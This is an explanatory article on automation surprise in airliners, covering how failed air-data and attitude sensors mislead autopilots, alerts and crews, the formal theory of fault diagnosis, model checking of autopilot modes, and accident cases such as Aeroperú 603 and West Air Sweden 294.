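# Automation surprise and the problem of knowing which parts of a failing automated system to trust

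## Automated flight and what can go wrong between sensor and pilot

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automatic equipment. An autopilot moves the control surfaces, an autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management computer calculates the route, heights and speeds that the other two follow. The pilots choose the targets and watch the results on their displays. Both the equipment and the pilots rely on measurements of how the aircraft is moving through the air, often from the same sensors. If one measurement goes wrong, a warning or a disagreement between two displays may alert the crew at once, but they may have no way to tell which sensors, computers, displays and warnings are still reliable.

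Other industries face the same difficulty. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), an early NASA study of the subject, Wiener and Curry invited readers to apply their points to air traffic control and nuclear power. But airliners supply the best evidence, because they carry flight recorders, investigators publish the recorded data, and airlines train crews in simulators where a researcher can fail a sensor on purpose.

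### From the pitot tube to the cockpit

An airliner calculates its speed through the air from two pressures. A pitot tube, an open tube on the nose that faces forward, measures the full pressure of the oncoming air. Static ports, small holes flush with the side of the fuselage, measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The difference between the two grows with speed, and at low speeds it is close to ½ρv², where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed. An air data computer subtracts the static pressure from the pitot pressure, solves for v and corrects for known errors in the installation. It uses a standard sea-level value for ρ, so the displayed speed follows the pressure on the wing, which matters for lift, rather than the aircraft's true speed. The same computer calculates altitude from the static pressure alone.

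A sensor and the computer that turns its signal into a usable value together form a source. The airspeed value leaves the source and goes to several places at once:

- the pilots' displays;
- the autopilot and autothrottle, which adjust pitch and thrust to hold a chosen speed;
- on many aircraft, envelope protection, which is flight-control software that limits or overrides pilot commands to keep the aircraft within set limits;
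- the computers that generate alerts, meaning any warning, caution or message by which the aircraft reports a condition to the crew.

If ice plugs both the mouth of a pitot tube and its drain hole, the pressure inside the tube can no longer change. If this happens at 250 knots near sea level, the trapped pressure is about 105 hectopascals higher than the static pressure outside. When the aircraft then climbs 1,000 feet at the same speed, the static pressure falls by about 36 hectopascals, the computed difference rises to 141, and the display shows roughly 290 knots. If only the mouth is blocked, the trapped air leaks out through the drain hole and the displayed speed falls towards zero. In both cases the computer calculates correctly from the pressures it receives, but its output is false data, a plausible but wrong value that the source presents as valid.

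When a blocked pitot tube makes the airspeed read too high, an autopilot holding a climb speed raises the nose to slow down, and the real speed falls. The false speed passes the aircraft's limit and sets off the overspeed warning. A monitor that compares the captain's airspeed with the first officer's reports a disagreement. Systems that adjust rudder travel to airspeed may also report faults because their inputs no longer match, and the autopilot may disconnect with its own alert. Meanwhile, the real speed falls far enough to correctly set off the stall warning, which uses a different sensor. The crew now has both an overspeed warning, for which they would reduce thrust or raise the nose, and a stall warning, for which they would lower the nose. The blocked tube caused all of these alerts, but on most aircraft none of them identifies it, because nothing on board measures whether a pitot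 tube is clear.

Wiener and Curry had already warned that one anomaly can lead to a large number of alerts, many of them superfluous or misleading. They counted 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747, and attributed the increase to a habit of adding a new device after each serious accident.

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air; beyond a critical value the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A small vane on the side of the nose swings to line up with the airflow, and its position becomes an electrical signal used for stall warning and envelope protection. On some aircraft the air data computer also uses angle of attack to correct the static pressure, so a bent or stuck vane can cause wrong airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit as well as a false stall warning. False angle-of-attack values can also trigger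 envelope protection. In 2008, they led the flight-control computers on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, to pitch the nose down.

Attitude, the aircraft's pitch and bank relative to the horizon, comes from gyroscopes and accelerometers in an inertial reference unit. The unit keeps a running total of measured rotations, so an error can persist after the disturbance that caused it. A false attitude tilts one pilot's artificial horizon, and if the autopilot is using the same unit, it will roll the aircraft until that display shows level flight. Many airliners house the air data computer and the inertial unit in a single box, so a failure there can corrupt airspeed, altitude and attitude together.

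Designers guard against sensor failures with redundancy. An airliner typically has separate airspeed sources for the captain, the first officer and a standby instrument. With three sources, a computer can use voting, which means comparing them and rejecting the one that disagrees with the others. With only two, comparing them reveals a disagreement but not which value is wrong. Voting also depends on the sources failing independently. If ice blocks two pitot tubes in the same cloud, that is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for the same reason. If the two false speeds agree, they will outvote the correct one.

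### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something expected, whether or not any part is broken. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) gives a similar definition, limited to the autoflight system, and credits it to the handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). *Advances in Aviation Psychology, Volume 2* (Taylor & Francis, 2017) traces the term back further, to Wiener and Curry. Their 1980 study does describe the phenomenon. In one of its reports from line pilots, an aircraft on autopilot turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed immediately, but the aircraft turned through more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted.

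Woods and Sarter found from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports that crews usually discover a misunderstanding of the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that show what the automation is doing. They notice when the aircraft flies past the point where the descent should have begun or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter considered the risk greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding command, when the pilot's understanding of it had gaps and when it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

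Much of this research concerns modes. A mode is the rule the autoflight system is following at a given moment, such as "hold this vertical speed" or "climb away from the runway". Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a working automated system is in. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) treated it as a problem for designers and trainers well beyond aviation. Some authors use "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" as near synonyms, but the difference matters to a crew in trouble because a surprise can also come from a fault in the system. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe) lists undetected sensor failures among the causes of surprise, along with poor interfaces and mistaken ideas of how the system works. Researchers also disagree about where to look for the cause. *Automation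 Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) distinguishes an approach that measures the individual pilot's thinking against a norm from one that studies how people and machines make sense of a situation together.

### Misunderstood automation, false data and faulty automation

A clear example of pilots misunderstanding working automation occurred on 11 February 1991, when an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow with 109 people on board. The crew had to abandon the landing and climb away, with the autopilot flying the climb. According to the summary by the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, the French accident investigators, the pilot thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, to 14 degrees nose-down. The autopilot was still engaged and set to climb, so it countered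 by swivelling the whole tailplane to 12 degrees nose-up. At the safety altitude, the autopilot changed mode and then disconnected because of the force on the column, which its design had prevented it from doing at lower altitudes.

The pilots now had manual control, but the tailplane was set for a steep climb and the engines were at go-around power, which also pushed the nose up. Even full elevator could not overcome the two together. The aircraft stalled three times, and each time it pitched down and recovered at 2.5 g. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator, counted three severe pitch-ups but described the speed at the top of each as near a stall. The crew regained control by reducing engine power and only later corrected the tailplane. No one on board was injured.

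The pilots had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but they did not know that the autopilot had been working against them. The NTSB pointed out that the wheel showing the tailplane's movement turned almost silently when the autopilot drove it, and that the aircraft gave no other warning of the motion. Three years later, at Nagoya in Japan, the crew of a China Airlines A300-600 fought the autopilot in the same way after one of them selected go-around by accident. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Flight data showed no failure of the engines, flight controls or structure. In October 1994, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* proposed modifying the flight control computers so that the autopilot would disengage in go-around mode.

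Many pilots cannot explain what working automation has done, even at a desk. Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events, asked for every explanation they could think of, and got back 178 usable questionnaires. In one event, the aircraft overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, much as it would under manual control after too sharp a turn, and 83.1% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In another, the flight management computer missed the altitudes it had to meet on a programmed descent, and 21.3% did so. Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the results. The test was limited because some events did not apply to the type of aircraft the pilot flew, and the pilots had no cockpit to inspect for clues. But they were under no time pressure, and none of the events involved a broken part.

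An automated system that acts on false data is still doing what its designers intended. Wiener and Curry describe a fatal 1979 accident of this kind. The Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, had an automatic device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after a Swift Aire aircraft left Los Angeles, a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although the right engine had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

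Automation can also produce wrong commands from good measurements. Wiener and Curry quote a report in which the device that levels an aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned and the aircraft descended too far before anyone noticed. They caution that they could not tell from the brief accounts available how much to blame on failed hardware, incorrect settings or pilots' wrong expectations. A crew in flight has the same difficulty and less time. The correct response also depends on the cause. Disconnecting the autopilot ends a conflict between the crew and a working autopilot, provided the crew also corrects the trim, and it removes a faulty autopilot from control. It does not correct a false airspeed, which stays on the display and continues to feed the alerts and any envelope protection.

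### The catch-22

The crew must now do what engineers call fault isolation, which means working out which part is faulty and removing its influence on the rest of the system. The pilots need evidence to decide what to trust, but that evidence may come from the faulty part. If they switch off the wrong part, they lose something that worked while the fault remains. Shutting down the left engine of the Nord 262 was an error of this kind. Automation leaves this sort of work to people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the operator becomes more crucial as control systems become more advanced.

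A 1976 take-off from Denver, also in Wiener and Curry's collection, shows that noticing a contradiction may not help much. A Texas International DC-9 had reached about 150 knots, the speed at which the pilot raises the nose, when the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off. Airspeed and pitch attitude both looked normal. The warning was false, and both pilots had experienced false ones on take-off before, but they could not know that this was another. Stopping at that speed would almost certainly take the aircraft off the runway, but if the warning was real, the aircraft might not fly. They stopped, and the aircraft overran the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as genuine.

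A crew with more time may still misdiagnose a problem. In a January 1995 recommendation based on seven accidents and incidents, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents described crews who notice the state of the aircraft, fail to understand its causes, and then lose time on analysis or reach a wrong one. One of the seven was an A310 approaching Paris Orly in September 1994. The crew selected a flap setting at 197 knots, two knots above its limit, and a speed protection changed the autoflight mode. The pilots saw the thrust levers move forward and pushed the nose down to counter the climb, without identifying the cause. The tailplane trimmed nose-up, the nose rose to nearly 60 degrees, and the recorded speed fell below 45 knots, where the autothrottle lost its speed data and disengaged. The crew had misunderstood automation that was working, and this led to the loss of a measurement as well. They recovered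 at about 800 feet.

Looking for a fault can distract pilots from flying the aircraft. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground.

Automation bias is a different failure, in which an operator accepts an automated system's output instead of checking it, and so misses a problem that triggered no alert or follows advice that other instruments contradict. The obvious advice for avoiding this bias, to question the system more, would have been of little use to the DC-9's pilots. They had a warning and two instruments that contradicted it, and doubting all three would have left them with no basis for deciding whether to stop.

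## Theory: why a detected fault is hard to locate

Engineers who write software for troubleshooting circuits face a simpler form of the crew's problem. They can see that a device gives the wrong output and want to know which part to replace. Two papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave a general method for finding the faulty part. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, set it out in formal logic. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built a program on the same idea, added probabilities and had the program choose what to measure next.

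### Conflicts and diagnoses

The method starts from a description of how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect, and it needs no list of the ways parts can fail. If an observation contradicts the description, at least one part must be faulty. A conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one from every conflict, and removing any part from it would leave some conflict with no part in the set.

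In Reiter's notation, SD is the description of the system, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that part c is abnormal. The parts c₁ to cₖ form a conflict if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)}

is inconsistent, which means that the description, the observations and the assumption that all these parts work cannot be true together. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every conflict. Researchers still use these definitions, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) repeats them almost unchanged.

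Suppose an airliner has three airspeed sources, A, B and C. A and B both show 250 knots, and C shows 290. Working sources should agree to within a few knots, so A and C cannot both be working, and B and C cannot both be working. The conflicts are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}. A and B agree, so they do not form a conflict.

C belongs to both conflicts, so {C} is a diagnosis. If C is working, A must be faulty to account for {A, C} and B must be faulty to account for {B, C}, so {A, B} is also a diagnosis. It contains more parts than {C}, but it is still minimal because removing either part would leave one conflict unexplained. All three sources could also be faulty, but Reiter leaves that possibility out because it assumes more faults than the readings require.

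With only two sources, a disagreement produces the single conflict {A, B} and the diagnoses {A} and {B}. If all the sources freeze at the same false speed, there is no conflict. Reiter's method then returns the empty set as its only diagnosis, which gives no reason to suspect any part.

The crew's position is worse because they see the sources only through other equipment. If each source has its own display and the displays can also fail, the conflicts become {A, display A, C, display C} and {B, display B, C, display C}. There are then six diagnoses instead of two: source C alone, display C alone, and four pairs that combine a fault in A or its display with a fault in B or its display.

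### When the majority is wrong

Reiter preferred diagnoses with a single faulty part, reasoning that people normally expect parts to fail independently. De Kleer and Williams built the same assumption into their program, which calculates the probability of several faults occurring together by multiplying their individual probabilities. If each airspeed source has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, A and B will both fail on about 1 flight in 100 million. {C} is then about 10,000 times as likely as {A, B}, and a computer that uses voting to reject C will almost always be right.

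Common-cause failures such as icing break the assumption of independence. The figures below are invented to show how much this matters. If {C} and {A, B} are the only possible explanations, and either would produce the readings the crew sees, the chance that the majority is right is the probability of {C} divided by the sum of the probabilities of {C} and {A, B}.

| Invented case | C fails alone | A and B fail together | Majority is right |
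|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% |
| Some risk of ice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Severe icing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

In severe icing, the majority is wrong about 91% of the time. Even if the blocked tubes agreed with each other only half the time, the majority would still be wrong in about 83% of the cases that looked like this one.

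The displays and the result of the vote look the same in all three cases. The crew would have to judge the risk from something else, such as the outside temperature or the clouds ahead. Two wrong sensors did outvote a correct one on Lufthansa flight 1829 in 2014, though those sensors measured angle of attack.

A fourth estimate can help even if it is poor, provided it does not fail for the same reason. Suppose D agrees with C and uses no air pressure; it could be the speed a pilot expects from the aircraft's pitch and thrust. The diagnoses are now {A, B} and {C, D}. If D is wrong 1 time in 100, independently of C, the probability of {C, D} is at most 1 in a million. Even with the middle row's figure for ice, {A, B} is ten times as likely. Adding D therefore raises the probability that A and B are wrong from 9% to 91%, although D is 100 times less reliable than an airspeed source.

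De Kleer and Williams knew that failures could be dependent. They wrote that their approach could be extended to such cases, but that this would take a great deal of data.

Even when parts do fail independently, careful reasoning can lead to the wrong part for a while. De Kleer and Williams gave an example with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. With all parts working, each multiplier would produce 6 and each adder 12. They assumed each part had a 1% chance of being faulty and planted two faults. The middle multiplier, which feeds both adders, produced 4, and the second adder produced 2 more than the sum of its inputs.

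After each reading, the program recalculated the probability of every diagnosis. To choose the next measurement, it used entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. Entropy is high when many diagnoses are about equally likely and close to zero when one dominates, so the program looked for the measurement that would leave the lowest entropy on average. The search went as follows:

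1. The first adder gave 10 instead of 12. Three parts became equally suspect, at about 32% each.
2. The second adder gave 12, the correct value, because the two faults cancelled each other there. This left the first multiplier and the first adder as the main suspects, at about 48% each.
3. The first multiplier gave 6, as it should. The program now put a probability of 94% on the first adder being the only faulty part, although that adder was working.
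4. The middle multiplier gave 4, which proved that it was faulty and that at least one other part was as well.
5. The third multiplier gave 6, and the correct pair of faults rose to 97%.

De Kleer and Williams suggested that a search could stop when the probability of one diagnosis approached a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. A technician who stopped at 90% here would have replaced a good adder. They chose this combination of faults because it was unusual. The technician could still correct the error by measuring another point in the circuit, but a crew cannot put a gauge inside a pitot tube.

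### Alerts that share a source

Several alerts can come from one faulty source, so their number is not a reliable measure of how strong the evidence is, although pilots may be tempted to treat it as one. Suppose the captain's display shows a speed above the aircraft's limit and the overspeed warning then sounds. Either the aircraft is too fast or the captain's airspeed source is producing false data. If the warning computer takes its speed from that same source, the warning will sound in both cases.

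Reiter proved that a new observation leaves the set of diagnoses unchanged if none of them predicts the opposite. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of probability:

odds after the alert = odds before × P(alert if too fast) ÷ P(alert if source false)

Once the display is above the limit, a working warning computer will sound the alert under either explanation, so the ratio is 1. If the crew thought the two explanations equally likely before the warning, they should still think so afterwards. Suppose instead that the warning came from a completely separate speed sensor, and that it sounded in 90% of real overspeeds and 1% of other cases (these figures are again invented). That warning would change even odds to 90 to 1.

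A warning that stays silent can be more informative than one that sounds. If the displayed airspeed is above the limit and no overspeed warning sounds, the crew learns that the warning computer may be faulty or using a different source from the display.

In the earlier example of a blocked pitot tube, one false airspeed could set off an overspeed warning, a rudder-system fault and an autopilot disconnection, while the angle-of-attack vane correctly set off a single stall warning. An aircraft in steady flight at low altitude cannot be both far too fast and about to stall, so the pitot source and the vane form a conflict, and either could be at fault. A crew that counted alerts would favor the pitot source three to one, but those three alerts all depend on the same airspeed reading, so there is only one piece of evidence on each side.

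To count correctly, a pilot has to know which sensors and computers each alert depends on. For every value it predicts, De Kleer and Williams's program stores the smallest sets of parts that would have to be working for the prediction to hold. When a prediction fails, that record becomes the conflict. An overspeed warning comes with no such record, so the pilots have to remember the connections from training or look them up, possibly while the warning is sounding.

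### Diagnosis in a process that cannot stop

De Kleer and Williams also assumed that a measurement does not affect the device, that a measured value stays the same, and that no part's behaviour depends on time. These assumptions rule out faults that come and go.

A blocked pitot tube breaks the last two assumptions. If ice seals the tube completely in level flight at 250 knots, the display will keep showing 250 knots. That reading will be correct, and a pilot will find that it agrees with the other displays, until the aircraft climbs, descends or changes speed. De Kleer and Williams pointed out that a faulty part in a circuit may likewise give the right output for its current inputs, so two matching values do not prove that the parts that produced them work.

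In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered what an operator can do when the process keeps moving. She wrote mainly about process plants, where people take over from automatic control when conditions become abnormal. People must stabilise some processes because they cannot shut them down, and her example was an aircraft in flight.

Bainbridge separated stabilising a process, which takes manual skill, from finding the fault, which takes knowledge, and argued that automation weakens both the skill and the knowledge. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and knowledge is hard to retrieve if a person seldom needs it. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring and suddenly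 has to take over must act on very little information.

Lack of practice can make diagnosis harder. Bainbridge described an operator who takes over, handles the controls clumsily and sets the process oscillating. The operator then finds it difficult to tell whether the oscillation comes from a fault or from their own actions, so in Reiter's terms the operator has become one of the parts that may be faulty.

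Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because it corrects for each change until the process is beyond its control. Bainbridge therefore thought that automatic systems should monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and should fail obviously.

How much an operator can diagnose before acting depends on how fast the process changes. If it can run for several minutes without intervention, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If a failure does its damage within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought the process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Between these extremes, operators can "buy time" with manual responses practised until they require no thought. She said this requires frequent practice in a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of how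 the system fails to be sure that the practised responses cover every kind of failure.

Bainbridge gave a nuclear reactor as her example of very fast failure and explicitly excluded aircraft. Her exclusion holds for much of a flight, but the DC-9 crew at Denver had to decide at once whether to believe the stall warning.

Stabilising first gives a crew time to diagnose a fault if the practised response is safe under every diagnosis that is still possible. In the three-source example, a crew can put off choosing between {C} and {A, B} if they have a way of flying that is safe in both cases. Slowing down until C shows 250 knots is not safe in both cases, because if C is faulty, the aircraft will then be flying at about 210 knots. The DC-9 crew had no option that was safe under every diagnosis still possible.

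Bainbridge also drew on Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, who had divided operators' behaviour into three levels. Skill-based behaviour, such as holding a steady pitch attitude, needs little conscious thought. In rule-based behaviour, the operator matches a familiar situation to a known response, as when a pilot recognises an engine fire and runs the checklist for it. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do from an understanding of the system.

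Reiter similarly distinguished diagnostic software that reasons from a system's design, as his did, from software that uses rules based on experience, such as "when this symptom appears, that part has failed in 90% of cases". Rules are quick to apply, but they cover only faults that someone has already met or imagined. Bainbridge thought it ironic that plants trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions did not cover a problem.

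Bainbridge added that practice alone does not determine which level a person works at. Uncertainty in the environment can make someone reason slowly through a familiar task instead of responding quickly. Contradictory displays create this uncertainty, and there may be little time to think when they do. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it.

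David Woods, who worked with Sarter on the studies of automation surprise, later used the term "disturbance management" for the work of containing a fault's effects in a running process while still looking for the fault. He contrasted it with repairing a device that is out of service. In a running process, the operators' own actions change what they see.

A crew can sometimes test an instrument by changing how the aircraft is flying and watching the display. If ice has completely sealed a pitot tube, adding thrust in level flight will raise the real speed but leave the displayed speed unchanged, so the crew can tell that the display is wrong. But if the aircraft also climbs, the trapped pressure makes the displayed speed rise, much as it would if the tube were clear and the aircraft were accelerating, and the blocked tube appears to be working. The result is even harder to interpret if an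 autopilot or autothrottle is responding to the false speed at the same time.

Responding to a fault can also remove evidence of it. Suppose the captain's and first officer's airspeed displays disagree, and the first officer switches to the captain's source. The two displays now agree and the disagreement alert goes away. If the captain's source was the faulty one, both pilots are looking at false data and have lost the comparison that revealed the fault.

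### Searching for surprises before the aircraft flies

Some surprises come from automation that is working as designed, and designers can look for these in advance because they have the rules it follows. To do this, Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, described both the autopilot and what a pilot might believe about it as state machines, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. Rushby then used model checking, in which a program runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and looks for a point where they no longer match.

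Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot, which armed the altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off. It switched to a separate mode for levelling off and disarmed the altitude capture, since that function had already been triggered.

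A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to select a faster climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and because the capture was no longer armed, nothing would stop the climb. The only warning was that a small display window had changed from "ALT" to blank. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

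Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: its current mode for controlling the climb, and whether the capture was armed. The imagined pilot believed only that the capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot turns it off. In Rushby's definition, the pilot's belief matches the autopilot if the pilot thinks the capture is on exactly when it is armed or the autopilot is already in its levelling mode.

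The program found a mismatch in 0.24 seconds. The sequence was the same as in the simulator: arm the capture, approach the altitude, select a new climb rate. Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a formal description by hand, and had proposed changes to the autopilot. When Rushby added their changes to his model, the program found that selecting "hold this altitude" would now disarm the capture without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected that, it found another mismatch if the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off. After a third change, it searched all seven remaining states and found no errors.

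He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event, "whoops", that reversed the pilot's belief about the capture at random moments. This produced many mismatches, but they no longer led to surprises when he added a light showing whether the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. A designer could use this approach to test whether an indicator would help before building it.

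This kind of search can find only mismatches between the two descriptions. Rushby presented the method as a way to look for surprises and did not claim it could prove there were none. He did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. He also noted that the method could not detect problems caused by a pilot who had too much to attend to or could not recall how the system worked.

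The models contained no sensors either. The aircraft's arrival at the chosen altitude was an event that changed the autopilot's state and the pilot's belief together. If a faulty altimeter triggered that event 1,000 feet too early, the imagined pilot would still be right about the autopilot's mode, and the program would report no error. A designer could add faulty sensors, much as Rushby added a forgetful pilot, but only with faults the designer had thought of.

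Rushby's model also reduced the flight to a sequence of events without durations. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with a simulation that represents events over time, again to find problems early in design.

None of this work shows how often two sources fail together in the conditions that aircraft actually meet, which is the figure that matters most in the three-source example. It also does not show how pilots reason. De Kleer and Williams's program began with 32 possible combinations of faults for a circuit of only five parts and revised their probabilities after every reading, which no one can do in their head. Rushby chose his imagined pilot's belief because it was plausible, and Bainbridge based her argument largely on process plants and laboratory studies. Researchers have to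 observe real crews to find out whether pilots with three conflicting airspeeds trust the majority or look for independent evidence, and the most detailed records of such crews come from accident investigations.

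## Accident reports: contradictory instruments and automation acting on false data

Investigators reconstruct most airliner accidents from two recorders. One stores measurements, control positions and alerts, and the other speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Together they can show, almost second by second, what the instruments displayed, what the automation did and what the pilots said. They do not show where a pilot was looking, and if the pilots died, no one can ask them what they believed. Hindsight bias also makes the correct instrument look more obvious than it was. Investigators rarely study flights on which a crew met a similar fault and landed without trouble, so their reports cannot show how often crews cope with such faults.

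### Altitude readings from the same blocked ports

Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757, took off from Lima for Santiago at 00:42 on 2 October 1996 with 70 people on board. Masking tape from a cleaning job was still on its static ports. *The Aeroperu B757 Accident*, a synopsis of the evidence, mentions tape on the left-side ports, while *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the Peruvian investigation, refers to tape on all of them. The altimeters and airspeed indicators themselves worked.

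At 200 to 300 feet, the pilots noticed that their airspeed and altitude readings were too low, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*. A windshear warning then sounded three times, although the air was calm. The crew declared an emergency and headed out over the sea, where they could see little outside in the dark.

Blocked static ports affect airspeed as well as altitude, because the air data computer subtracts static pressure from pitot pressure. If tape completely seals the ports before takeoff, an aircraft climbing through 1,000 feet at 170 knots will show an altitude of zero and a speed of about 85 knots. On Flight 603 the altitude readings rose later, so some air was getting past the tape, but the pressure inside the system could still lag far behind the pressure outside.

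In a descent the error reverses. If the ports hold the pressure of 9,000 feet while the aircraft flies just above the sea at a real speed of 200 knots, the display will show about 440 knots. If the aircraft then slows by 50 knots, to 150, the reading will fall by less than 20 knots, to about 425.

Overspeed and stall warnings can sound together, as they did on Flight 603, because they rely on different sensor data. The overspeed warning depends on the false airspeed, but the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, depends on angle-of-attack vanes that the tape did not affect.

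The crew worked out that the static system was giving false readings, according to Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who compiled early reports of the accident. They turned back towards Lima at 1,500 feet, using the radio altimeter in place of the static system's altitude reading. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the surface below, so the tape could not affect it.

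Nearer the airport, the ground-proximity warning sounded. It uses the radio altimeter, which was working. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, and the controller said the radar showed 9,000 feet. The captain then began to descend. The aircraft struck the sea about half an hour after take-off, and everyone on board died. Searchers recovered altimeters stuck at over 9,000 feet.

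The altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft, not from a radar measurement. An airliner's transponder answers a radar signal by transmitting the altitude from the aircraft's air data system, and on Flight 603 that system was connected to the taped ports. The controller had therefore read the aircraft's false altitude back to its crew. Fear of Landing's *"It must be fictitious!" Aeroperu 603* recounts that the same thing had happened earlier in the flight, when the controller "confirmed" an altitude of 4,000 feet that matched the altimeter.

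Fear of Landing adds that the controller's speed figure also came from the transponder, but Mode C transponder messages carry only altitude. Radar normally calculates ground speed from the aircraft's successive positions, so the controller could have given the crew a useful independent check on their airspeed, even though wind would make the two speeds differ.

By the end, the altimeters and the controller contradicted the radio altimeter and the ground-proximity warning. Each pair amounted to one piece of evidence. The pilots had already identified the static system as the problem, so they could have known which pair to believe, but only if they remembered that the transponder also used that system. Ladkin writes that the captain believed the controller. That is a reasonable inference from the captain's decision to descend, but no recorder could confirm it.

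### When the displays stopped showing that they disagreed

The pilots of West Air Sweden flight 294 lost control within seconds, although two of their three attitude indicators were correct. On 8 January 2016, their Bombardier CRJ200 was carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø at 33,000 feet on a moonless night. The captain's display took its pitch and bank from one inertial reference unit, the co-pilot's display used a second, and a standby instrument worked independently of both.

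The captain was flying and briefing the co-pilot on the approach when the first unit began to produce a false pitch reading, according to *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016), by the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK).

| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pitch on the captain's display begins to rise from about 1° |
| 2 | It reaches about 15° nose-up and the captain exclaims; the autopilot disconnects immediately afterwards |
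| 3 | A caution chime sounds, and the elevators move to push the nose down |
| 5 | The false pitch passes 30°, and red arrows on the captain's display point down |
| 13 | Red arrows on the two pilots' displays point in opposite directions |
| 17 | The aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed of 315 knots |
| 30 | The co-pilot makes a distress call |
| 80 | The aircraft hits the ground upside down |

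The displays could reveal the fault because each compared its own pitch and bank with the other's. If either value differed by more than 4° for 0.7 seconds, an amber caution appeared on both displays, followed about a second later by a chime and a message on the central display.

But the displays also had a decluttering function for extreme attitudes. If a display showed the nose more than 30° up or 20° down, or a bank of more than 65°, it removed secondary information and added red arrows pointing back to level flight. The designers had classed the disagreement caution as secondary, so the display removed that too.

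The false pitch rose at about 6° per second, so the caution would have appeared roughly a second and a half after the fault began. The captain's display would have removed it at second 5, after about three and a half seconds. The caution could stay longer on the co-pilot's display, which still showed a normal attitude, until the dive became steep enough to declutter that display too. By second 13, the captain's display showed an instruction to lower the nose, the co-pilot's showed one to raise it, and neither showed a caution.

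Decluttering helps a pilot recover if the displayed attitude is true. Here a false attitude triggered the decluttering, which removed the evidence that the attitude was false. The display could also replace the horizon with a red failure flag, but only if the system detected that its attitude information had failed. The inertial unit was sending false data marked as valid, so the false horizon stayed on the screen.

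The crew had enough evidence to identify the faulty display. *CRJ2, en-route, northern Sweden, 2016* points out that the standby horizon matched the co-pilot's display. A real rise of 6° per second at that speed would have pressed both pilots hard into their seats. A switch between the pilots could have sent the second unit's attitude data to both displays. The "bank angle" voice alert, which began around second 12, also used data from the second unit, but the alert did not indicate its source.

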